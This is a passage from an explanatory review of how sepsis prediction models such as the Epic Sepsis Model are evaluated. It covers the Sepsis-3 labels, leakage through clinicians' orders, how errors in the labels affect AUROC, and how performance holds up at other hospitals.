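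To test whether this reduces accuracy, the researchers trained a model to predict the SOFA score directly. Forecasting did slightly better on eICU and slightly worse on MIMIC-III. In both cases, the typical error was about 1.5 to 1.6 SOFA points, which is large when the label depends on a rise of 2 points.

*Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* reports more recent Sepsis-3 results, also on MIMIC-III. The F1 score in the table combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. The first method has no AUROC because it outputs only yes or no.

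| Method, predicting 24 hours ahead | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the measurements, then apply the rule | 0.31 | – |
| Similar network, predicting the label directly | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Gradient boosting on hourly data, predicting the label directly | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Gradient boosting with added summaries of trends, predicting the label directly | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The F1 scores are close together, and Staniek and colleagues conclude that the long prediction horizon limits all four methods more than their design does. The results also suggest that a developer can make the rule explicit without losing much accuracy. They are less informative about how much circularity inflates the AUROC of direct predictors, because every method in the table is scored against the same Sepsis-3 labels.

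In both studies, the program also forecasts only one half of the Sepsis-3 definition, how the patient's organs will function. It takes the other half, the suspicion of infection from the first 24 hours, as given. It can therefore warn a doctor that a patient with a suspected infection is likely to get worse, but it can't identify an infection that nobody has suspected yet.

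## Do the warnings come before clinicians suspect sepsis?

Clinicians order the cultures and antibiotics that a Sepsis-3 label requires, so the label depends on whether somebody suspected an infection as well as on how ill the patient was. If nobody ever suspects one, the labelling program records no sepsis and counts an alarm from the model as false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* acknowledges that its labels cover only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. Clinicians recognised all of these infections at some point, so a warning helps only if it comes early enough to change what they do. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model mostly failed to warn them that early. Version 2 has done better, but differences between the studies of the two versions make the improvement hard to measure.

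### Orders as clues

Suppose a nurse finds a patient confused at 2 p.m. and a doctor orders a lactate test ten minutes later. When the model recalculates its score at 2:15, the order is already in the record, so the model can use the fact that it was placed. If the score rises because of the order, the alert only reflects what the doctor already suspected. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that leakage checks don't address this problem, because the timestamps are all valid.

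Removing the orders from the inputs helps only partly. A worried team also measures blood pressure more often, and a lactate result exists only because someone asked for it. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites an example in which patients with a *normal* white blood cell count from a test at an unusual time were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count. Presumably, a doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is already worried about the patient.

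Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models could perform using such clues by training neural networks on the itemised charges from the first day of hospital stays. Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The charges show that staff took a blood culture or gave a drug, but the data contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The table compares these models' AUROCs with the best published AUROCs from models that used full patient records at two hospitals.

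| Outcome | Charges from the first day | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charge-based models did this well with less data than the full-record models, which always had 24 hours. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the "first day" of charges covered only half an hour. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar AUROCs may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should beat these figures before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

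The experiment shows that care activity alone is enough for a high AUROC, though none of the three outcomes was sepsis. Models with access to vital signs and test results might rely on those measurements instead. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so the orders and the measurements carry much of the same information, and two models can reach similar AUROCs using different inputs.

Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, studied 1,164 emergency patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Of those with sepsis, 99% had a lactate test at some point in their visit, compared with 49% of the others. A rule that called everyone with a lactate test high-risk, whatever the result, would therefore have an AUROC of roughly (0.99 + 0.51)/2 = 0.75. That is probably too high for an ordinary emergency department, because the researchers had added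 patients who met SEP-1, which requires a lactate test. Some of the tests also came hours into the visit, too late for an early warning. Still, the rule would do about as well as some published models, even though it uses no measurements.

### Scores from before the first order

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's AUROC came from scores calculated after clinicians had reacted. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% met the CDC surveillance criteria or the SEP-1 criteria for sepsis. Hospital records don't show when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the researchers used a recorded action as a stand-in, or recognition proxy: the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. They took each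 patient's highest score before a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. Sensitivity and PPV are calculated at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic hospitalizations, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria. For scores from before the first order, the PPV was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert did not single out patients at higher risk. Kamran and colleagues conclude that version 1 does not help identify sepsis before clinicians recognise it.

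The AUROC of 0.47 probably understates the model's performance a little. For patients without sepsis, the analysis seems to have used the highest score from the whole stay, which lasted a median of 86 hours. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, and the first order usually came even sooner. Their highest score was therefore taken from far fewer scores, which lowers the AUROC when records aren't matched for length. This objection applies less to the low PPV, because staff would have received the false alerts from those long stays.

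An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. The median septic patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders when clinicians placed the first of the four orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's drop might therefore have happened even if it had not used clinicians' orders. The other 0.06 roughly indicates how much it depended on them. Kamran and colleagues suspect that this dependence is partly due to version 1's use of antibiotics as an input.

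The result also depends on which order researchers take as the first sign of recognition:

| Version 1 scores from before the first order for | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.61 |
| Antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| A blood culture | 0.53 |
| A lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
| Any of the four | 0.47 |

Fluids make almost no difference because only 29% of the septic patients had an order for them, and it typically came a few minutes after they met the criteria. Blood cultures make the biggest difference of any single order, perhaps because doctors order them when they strongly suspect an infection. A lactate test was the first of the four orders in 47% of the septic hospitalizations, but some hospitals order it routinely as a screening test, so the cut-off there may come before anyone has suspected sepsis. The cut-off can also come too late, because a doctor can worry about a patient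 for an hour before ordering anything.

### Why version 2 lost so little

The multicentre study of version 2 applied a similar restriction, using the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture of any body fluid. Across its four health systems, the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Patients the model correctly flagged crossed the alert threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system.

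Changes to the model probably explain much of the difference from the Michigan result. Epic revised it after researchers criticised version 1, including its use of antibiotics as an input, and version 2 was also trained locally. The multicentre study also ran version 1 on the same patients with the same proxy, which is a fairer comparison than one between separate papers, and the older model performed less well.

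But other differences make the two drops in AUROC hard to compare. The Michigan study covered inpatients, who typically stayed for days, while the multicentre study also included emergency visits. In two of its four health systems, half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so shortening the septic patients' records disadvantages the model less. The multicentre study also excluded 10% to 30% of septic encounters because the patient met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, when version 2's scores are unreliable. Clinicians had probably recognised many of these cases at once. Finally, staff were seeing version 2's alerts, so some of the first orders may have been responses to them, and an alert that prompts a culture always appears to precede the clinicians' suspicion.

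A cut-off at an order can also change which patients are compared and how common sepsis is among them. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that a drop in AUROC after such a cut-off doesn't directly measure how much clinicians' judgement had contributed.

### Early compared with what?

Warning time depends on which event it is measured against. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, measured it against the rise in SOFA score. They studied version 1 of the model at two public hospitals in Houston in 2023, where 5,433 of 145,885 emergency visits met Sepsis-3. The model alerted staff in 2,253 of the septic cases (41%), half before onset and half after, so the median warning time was 0 minutes. The 80% range ran from almost seven hours after onset to 12 hours before it.

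Only 550 of the patients with sepsis (10%) developed it within six hours after an alert, the period Epic recommends for judging the model. The paper gives a higher sensitivity for this period, 14.7%, because the calculation counts septic patients whose alerts came earlier or later as not having sepsis.

Some of the delay arose because the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so a high score could go unseen until then. Even an alert that came before the SOFA rise may have come after the doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and the study didn't measure how often this happened.

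Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that the alert adds little, partly because clinicians treated 3,180 septic patients without one. But their sepsis label required blood cultures and antibiotics, so clinicians had treated every patient it counted as septic, with or without an alert. The study therefore couldn't identify septic patients whom both the clinicians and the model missed.

A survey suggests that even an accurate prediction of Sepsis-3 onset may come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres to read short case descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. The clinicians suggested starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that perfectly predicts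 this onset up to six hours ahead would, in an average case, first raise an alarm an hour after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment. Weissman and colleagues warn that using such predictions to prompt treatment could delay it.

The survey used only eight cases, and clinicians reading a vignette for a study may spot sepsis sooner than they would on a busy night shift. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey didn't measure how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. The Michigan records reflect what doctors actually did. In those records, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria, although a quarter came more than 11 hours before. The Michigan study used different criteria from the survey, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that treatment often begins before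 patients meet the criteria for sepsis.

An alert that comes after the first order may still be useful. A doctor might order a lactate test and then get busy with another patient, and a reminder could lead to earlier antibiotics. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the Michigan study by saying that organisations using the same model in different workflows had reported better patient outcomes. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner with version 1. An AUROC can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure what staff do after an alert.

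### Patients whom nobody suspects

A warning system could help most with patients whose clinicians haven't thought of sepsis, but a model may also have the least data on these patients. Prasad and colleagues call this problem diagnostic suspicion bias. They describe a sepsis model by Delahanty and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers replaced missing values with −9,999 because this improved performance. If no one had ordered a lactate test, the model received a lactate of −9,999. A model can learn from such a value that patients without a lactate test rarely have sepsis. That is true on average, but only because doctors usually order the test when they suspect sepsis.

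Prasad and colleagues describe a danger they call an "awareness deadlock". An elderly patient arrives with vague tiredness and nearly normal vital signs. The doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no tests, so the model gives a low score, which reassures the doctor. This patient would have been better off without the model. They present this as a theoretical risk and report no cases, but they note that a review of 107 clinical prediction models found none that accounted for why a measurement was present or missing.

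Their remedy is to use only information that staff collect from nearly every patient on arrival. They built a simple model from age, sex and the first set of vital signs, including the level of consciousness. A second model added whether the patient had a major chronic illness and three yes-or-no questions:

- Did the patient have fatigue or an altered mental state?
- Had someone already raised a concern about a bacterial infection, for example at a clinic?
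- Did the patient have a local symptom, such as flank pain, together with a general sign of infection or inflammation, such as fever?

The researchers tested both models on patients from four emergency departments in the Boston area. The first model's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79, and the second's was 0.78 to 0.83. These are lower than many published figures, but a doctor's decision to order a test can't raise them. The second model does use other people's suspicions, because it includes a question about earlier concerns.

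At a threshold meant for screening, the second model caught 79% of septic patients on average and wrongly flagged a third of the others. About half of its alerts were correct, but only because the researchers had added patients who were likely to have sepsis. Among the randomly chosen patients, about 4% had sepsis, so with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, roughly one alert in eleven would be correct. Prasad and colleagues suggest that such a model could prompt staff to order a lactate test or recheck the vital signs soon, which does less harm than unnecessary antibiotics if the alert is wrong.

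Chart reviewers used the notes to answer the three questions, and busy triage nurses might answer them less carefully. The sepsis labels also required blood cultures and antibiotics, so even in this study a patient whose sepsis everyone missed would have counted as a negative.

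## How often is the label wrong, and what does that do to AUROC?

Doctors in two Swedish studies reviewed patients' records and rejected about one in ten of the Sepsis-3 labels that a program had assigned. Such errors lower a model's AUROC if they occur at random, but can raise it if the program and the model wrongly classify the same patients as septic.

### Checking labels against patients' records

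Valik, Ward and colleagues (*Validation of automated sepsis surveillance based on the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria*, 2020) wrote a labelling program for the general wards of a Swedish academic centre. To label a patient septic, the program required a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a rise of 2 SOFA points. Infectious-disease doctors then read 1,000 records without seeing its labels. They judged a patient septic if the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria and had at least a possible infection. Duré, Jonmarker and colleagues (*Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection*, 2025) ran a similar check on 426 emergency visits at a Stockholm hospital, but their reviewers were not blinded to the program.

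The review *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance* gives lower figures for ASE, the CDC's surveillance definition. Part of that gap is deliberate, because ASE was measured against Sepsis-3, as Valik and colleagues note, and the two definitions use different organ criteria. In the table, sensitivity is the share of septic patients who got the label, and PPV is the share of labelled patients who were septic.

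| Label | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, general wards (Valik and colleagues) | 89% | 88% |
| The same, only sepsis that began in hospital | 79% | 88% |
| The same, counting only blood cultures | 74% | 91% |
| Sepsis-3, emergency admissions (Duré and colleagues) | 95% | 92% |
| ASE (*The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance*) | 70% | 70% |

The sensitivity estimates are uncertain because they depend heavily on a few records. Valik's reviewers read 326 records of patients without a suspected infection and found sepsis in two. Those 326 records represent 63,174 admissions, so the two patients account for about 390 missed cases, more than a third of the estimated total. In the Stockholm study, a single record accounts for about 360 of roughly 410 missed visits. The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are 80% to 96% in Valik's study and 76% to 98% in the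 Stockholm study.

The PPVs depend on what counts as an infection. Duré and colleagues confirmed the label in 129 of the 140 labelled visits they checked, but they judged the infection probable or definite in only 52. If possible infections didn't count, the PPV would be 37% instead of 92%. That standard is probably too strict, because doctors often can't prove a real infection, but it shows roughly how many labels depend on an uncertain infection.

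Both studies also checked whether a patient had sepsis at some point, which is easier to get right than the hour it began. Valik and colleagues excluded time in intensive care, the source of data for many published models. Among admissions that included an intensive-care stay, the PPV was 80%.

In Maryland, Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019) found that only 7% of patients with a Sepsis-3 label had a billing code for sepsis (*Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping*). This is weak evidence about the label's accuracy, because doctors often treat sepsis without coding it. In Valik's data, only 13% of labelled patients had such a code, yet reviewers confirmed 88% of the labels they checked. Physicians also reviewed cases identified by Henry and colleagues' own label, a version of ASE that accounts for chronic illness, and confirmed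 79% of them.

### Where the errors come from

Duré and colleagues investigated their 11 false positives. Five patients had organ dysfunction with another cause: an injury, respiratory failure without infection, a bone-marrow disease, dehydration, and a stroke followed by seizures. Four had a baseline SOFA score of 1 and rose by one point, but the program counted a rise of two because it used a baseline of zero. One didn't meet the infection criteria, and one had a wrongly recorded consciousness score. In all 11 cases, doctors couldn't rule out sepsis at first, so they started antibiotics, which they stopped soon afterwards.

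Mistaking chronic disease for new damage can cause far more errors than this. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* tested a labelling program with and without patients' SOFA scores from before admission. The program wrongly labelled 27% of patients who didn't have sepsis as septic without those scores, and 1% with them.

Most of the missed cases came from incomplete records. In Valik's study, the most common reason was that staff had described breathing trouble or confusion only in free text. The Stockholm program missed five patients. Four had a suspected infection, but the program didn't detect their lung dysfunction because staff hadn't entered the amount of oxygen correctly. Patients also can't get the label if nobody cultures their infection. The fifth patient had blood cultures taken on a geriatric ward, but the emergency department didn't repeat them after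 the transfer.

These gaps affect some patients more than others. Valik and colleagues had liver and consciousness data for 38% to 55% of infections present on arrival but only 3% to 30% of those acquired in hospital, which may be one reason the program caught fewer of the hospital-acquired cases. Both Swedish programs also estimated blood oxygen from a fingertip sensor when there was no arterial sample. These sensors tend to read too high in people with darker skin, which can hide lung dysfunction. ASE recognises failing lungs or circulation only if the patient receives ventilation or vasopressors, so it is more likely to miss organ failure in patients without access to intensive care.

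### How much doctors disagree

In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent five written cases to intensive-care physicians, and 94 replied. Each case described a patient's course from arrival to outcome, and every patient had a suspected or confirmed infection and signs of organ dysfunction. In the control case, the patient had bacteria in the blood, shock and multiple organ failure, and 99% of the physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock. Between 31% and 49% made that diagnosis in each of the other four cases. Overall agreement was poor (kappa 0.29), and without the control it was close to chance (0.11). Physicians who felt strongly confident in using the definitions agreed with one another no more than the rest.

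The physicians mostly knew the definitions but read the cases differently. Among those who rejected severe sepsis and explained why, about half thought the organ dysfunction was absent or too mild, 22% thought the infection hadn't caused the dysfunction, and 19% saw no infection. The survey took place in 2015 and used the older categories, but Sepsis-3 requires the same judgements about infection and its effects. The survey also included no cases that were clearly not sepsis, so agreement across a whole hospital would be higher.

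In *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit* (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019), doctors assessed 249 real patients with signs of inflammation, using the older definition of sepsis. The investigators at the patients' hospitals and three outside experts all agreed that 69 had sepsis and 106 didn't. They were not unanimous about the other 74 (30%). Agreement was worst for chest infections, where the average kappa between first and later diagnoses was 0.24, compared with 0.70 for other sites. Of the 106 patients judged free of sepsis, 57% had received antibiotics, and their median SOFA score was 4. If their baseline SOFA score is assumed to be zero, a fair number of them could have received a Sepsis-3 label.

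Chart reviewers agree more closely, with a kappa of 0.75 between Valik's two reviewers and 0.83 between the two in Hong Kong. They followed written criteria and saw many straightforward cases. Trained reviewers can therefore apply Sepsis-3 consistently, but other doctors might not call the same patients septic.

When a case divides physicians evenly, neither label is clearly wrong, but the dehydrated patient in Stockholm and the control in the survey both had a clear answer. Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the measured error rate. Their random slips count as label errors, which makes the label look worse than it is, while mistakes they share with the program go unnoticed and make it look better. Like the program, Duré's reviewers assumed a baseline of zero when they found no earlier measurement, so unrecorded kidney disease could mislead both.

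### Random errors lower the AUROC

Let A be the model's AUROC against the truth, a the share of labelled positives who don't have sepsis, and b the share of labelled negatives who do. Suppose that the errors are unrelated to the model's inputs within each true class. The model then scores a wrongly labelled patient like any other patient with the same true condition, and

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

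To see why, pick one labelled positive and one labelled negative at random. With A = 0.90, a = 0.30 (the figure for ASE) and b = 0.02, the possibilities are:

| True condition of the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686 | 0.90 |
| Both labels wrong | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Both septic, or both not | 0.308 | 0.50 |

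Multiplying across and adding the results gives an observed AUROC of 0.772. A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would look mediocre because both members of almost a third of the pairs have the same true status. With the error rates from Valik's study (a = 0.12, b = 0.014), the same model would score 0.85.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove a more general version of the formula. It implies that random errors don't change which of two models has the higher AUROC, although they shrink the gap between them, here by about a third. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) and *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) both find that developers can train a model to maximise AUROC on such labels without knowing the error rates. Charoenphakdee and colleagues add a condition on the loss,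 the penalty that training minimises. The penalties for ranking a pair wrongly and rightly by the same margin must add up to a constant. The common logistic loss doesn't meet this condition, so training with it may produce a different model.

By the same formula, even a perfect model would have an observed AUROC of only 0.84 when a = 0.30 and b = 0.02. Yet the emergency-department model by Delahanty and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, using labels that Giacobbe and colleagues list as Rhee's surveillance criteria, the forerunner of ASE. Either those labels were much more accurate than ASE's 70% PPV suggests, or their errors weren't random.

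### Errors that follow the inputs can raise it

In a hypothetical hospital with the same error rates, a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, the model relies heavily on creatinine and gives each patient either a high or a low score.

| Patients | Label | Number | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, recognised | Sepsis | 70 | 63 |
| Chronic kidney disease, no sepsis | Sepsis | 30 | 30 |
| Sepsis, never cultured | No sepsis | 18 | 0 |
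| Everyone else | No sepsis | 882 | 90 |

For a yes-or-no score, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Measured against the labels, the model flags 93 of 100 positives and 90 of 900 negatives, for an AUROC of 0.92. Measured against patients' true sepsis status, it flags 63 of 88 septic patients and 120 of 912 others, for an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC is higher against the labels because flagging the kidney patients and not flagging the patients nobody cultured both count as correct. If the label errors had been random, the formula would have given an AUROC of 0.70 against the labels, below the true 0.79.

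There is evidence that real labels and models share mistakes of this kind. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025), Chaganti, Singh and colleagues at Siemens Healthineers and Duke University computed both Sepsis-3 and ASE labels for emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV. Only 52% of the 10,175 patients with a Sepsis-3 label also met ASE. The rest were more likely to have underlying kidney, liver or clotting disorders. The models, which used routine blood tests and vital signs, also had lower specificity in patients with these disorders, between 47% and 70% compared with 80% overall.

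Label errors can also correlate with the model's inputs because of how clinicians respond to a worsening patient. *Defining Posttraumatic Sepsis for Population-Level Research* notes that when an injured patient's organ function worsens without infection, staff may take cultures and start antibiotics as a precaution. The patient then meets both Sepsis-3 criteria, and the same measurements that worried the staff raise the model's score.

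More data wouldn't correct a model trained on such labels, because the model would keep learning that these patients are septic. Errors that depend on the inputs can do less harm if they are more common near the boundary between the classes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) finds that training can still recover the right ranking from such labels under certain conditions. This error pattern may fit patients with a borderline SOFA rise, but not those with severe chronic kidney disease, who can be far from the boundary and still get the wrong label.

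The chart reviews described earlier didn't compare models' scores for correctly and wrongly labelled patients, so they can't be used to estimate how much shared errors inflate published AUROCs.

### Training with uncertain labels

Chaganti and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by combining the two labels. Models trained on Sepsis-3 alone or ASE alone each had an AUROC of 0.88, and a model based on their consensus reached 0.90. The gain was statistically significant but hard to interpret, because the study scored the consensus model against consensus labels, and patients who meet both definitions are probably easier to recognise than patients who meet only one. The researchers also excluded more than 11,000 patients whose Sepsis-3 status was unclear, such as those with a sepsis billing code but no qualifying rise in SOFA, although a hospital running the model would have to include such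 patients.

Another approach is to do without labels. *Unsupervised clustering for sepsis identification in large-scale patient data* grouped intensive-care patients from five Canadian centres by similarity, starting from 592 variables. The method doesn't name the groups, though, and the researchers used ASE as a familiar comparison when they examined them.

Developers could also keep the doctors' disagreement in the data. If 46 of 94 physicians diagnose severe sepsis, as happened with two of Rhee's cases, the patient gets a "soft" label of 0.49 instead of a yes or no. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses such averages to estimate the highest AUROC that any model could reach. For sepsis, that would indicate how much of a model's shortfall comes from inherently ambiguous cases. One part of the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of doctors per case and another with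 the cube root of the number of cases, so halving both parts takes four times as many doctors per case and eight times as many cases. Rhee and colleagues had 94 doctors but only five cases, while Valik and colleagues had 1,000 records but only one or two reviewers for most of them.

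## What happens when a model moves to another hospital?

External validation tests a trained model on patients from a place or period that its developers didn't use. For sepsis, the AUROC at a new hospital isn't a safe guide to whether the model generalises, because the labels come from that hospital's own records and sometimes from a different labelling rule. Researchers still tend to conclude that a model generalises if its AUROC stays about the same, and that it doesn't if the AUROC falls.

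### Four things that can change

- Patients: a cancer centre has many very ill patients without sepsis, who are harder to tell apart from septic ones than people with minor injuries are.
- Measurement habits: one hospital runs the same blood tests on everyone each morning, while another orders them only when a doctor is worried. A missing result means something different in each.
- Treatment practice: doctors who start antibiotics early may prevent the organ failure that a model has learned to expect.
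- The label: the new hospital's records may lack cultures, or its labelling program may use another baseline or onset rule.

Different treatment practices can change the label even if both hospitals compute it with the same program. A hospital that takes more cultures and gives more antibiotics will find more suspected infections among identical patients.

A change in the label alone can lower the AUROC. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients and run the same model, which either flags a patient or doesn't.

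| Patients in each hospital | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 50 | 40 |
| Mild infection and old kidney damage, no sepsis | 50 | 45 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 90 |

The first hospital's program sets every patient's baseline SOFA score to zero, so it labels all 100 patients in the top two rows septic. The model flags 85% of them and 10% of the others, for an AUROC of 0.875. The second hospital's program looks up earlier creatinine results and labels only the 50 patients who have sepsis. Against those labels, the AUROC falls to 0.83, although the model and the patients are the same and the second label is better. If the second hospital had also used a baseline of zero, its AUROC would have been 0.875 too, and half of the labelled patients at each hospital would not have had sepsis.

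### The hidden hospital in the 2019 challenge

The PhysioNet Challenge 2019 used the same labelling rule for every hospital. The organisers, Reyna, Josef and colleagues, published the records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory (*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, 2020). They withheld the records of another 24,819 patients from those two systems and a third that they didn't name. Over a hundred teams entered, and the organisers ran each team's chosen algorithm once on the full hidden data.

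Each algorithm had to predict sepsis or no sepsis for every hour of a patient's stay. The organisers scored these predictions with their own utility measure, which gives the most credit for an alarm six hours before onset and subtracts points for missed cases and, less heavily, for false alarms. A perfect algorithm scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. The organisers also calculated each algorithm's AUROC and used rank correlation to compare how the algorithms ranked in different hospital systems. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same in two systems, and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

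| Hospital systems compared | Rank correlation, AUROC | Rank correlation, utility |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess and the hidden system | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| Emory and the hidden system | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Judged by AUROC, the best algorithms were still the best in the hidden system. Judged by utility, a team's results in the first two systems said nothing about how it would do in the third. (The correlations describe only the order of the algorithms. They would be just as high if every AUROC had dropped by 0.1.)

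The alarm threshold is a likely reason for the difference. If scores at a new hospital are half as high, perhaps because staff there order fewer tests, the AUROC stays the same, but an algorithm that raises an alarm above 0.5 may rarely raise one. Reyna and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they report that algorithms tended to underperform in the hidden system if they had learned one hospital's data-collection patterns.

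### Three countries and two labelling rules

Moor and colleagues studied 156,309 intensive-care stays in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, 17% of them with sepsis. They trained a separate neural network on each of four databases. To simulate a move to a new hospital, they took each database in turn, ran the three networks trained on the other databases, and used the highest of the three scores.

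| Average over the four databases | Same database | Other databases |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| PPV when catching 80% of septic patients | 39% | 29% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

The researchers resampled every test set so that 17% of patients had sepsis. At that share, the PPVs imply that the proportion of patients without sepsis who set off an alarm rose from about 25% to 40%. The warning time fell by half, which AUROC doesn't measure.

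Part of the fall may come from the labels. The researchers applied the usual rule for suspected infection to MIMIC-III and the Amsterdam database, but relied on repeated doses of antibiotics for eICU and HiRID. They compared the two rules in the databases where both could be applied. In MIMIC-III, 69% of the patients who met either rule met both. In Amsterdam, the figure was only 42%, because most patients there had come for surgery and many received preventive antibiotics. Among Amsterdam patients who had not come for surgery, it was 78%. Testing a network trained on MIMIC-III on HiRID therefore changed both the patients and the label. Both also changed between Boston and Berlin in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, where performance also fell and the Berlin label relied on antibiotics alone.

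Measurement habits are another plausible cause. Moor and colleagues excluded data on antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors from the network's inputs so that its predictions couldn't depend on doctors having already started treatment. But they included whether and how often staff had measured each of 59 vital signs and laboratory values. They found that the pattern of laboratory testing was itself informative. Relying on that pattern can lead to wrong predictions in a hospital with different routines.

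They also removed every eICU hospital where fewer than 15% of patients met Sepsis-3. They reasoned, sensibly, that such a low share probably meant that records were incomplete and that some patients labeled negative had sepsis. As a result, the AUROC of 0.761 describes hospitals where the label seemed to work, and a hospital with incomplete records or less sepsis can't assume that the figure applies to it.

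### Why version 1 of the Epic model fell to 0.63

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of the septic patients, 183 were flagged and had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors could have learned something new from the model in at most 7% of sepsis cases.

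The two AUROCs measure different things. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used the CDC's surveillance criteria, or a billing code accompanied by SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

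These choices could account for the whole gap. In the later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87, higher than any Epic reported, when scores from after patients met the sepsis criteria were included. Leaving out those scores was enough to lower the AUROC to 0.62, almost the same as the 2021 result.

The lower figure is still more useful to a hospital that wants warnings before its doctors act, but it may be a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital.

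Other evidence shows that the hospital matters too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of version 1, one of which covered nine hospitals, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. With 922,754 patients, however, there is so little chance variation that even modest differences would produce such a high percentage. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. In such hospitals, patients without sepsis also tend to have abnormal measurements.

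### Version 2 in four health systems

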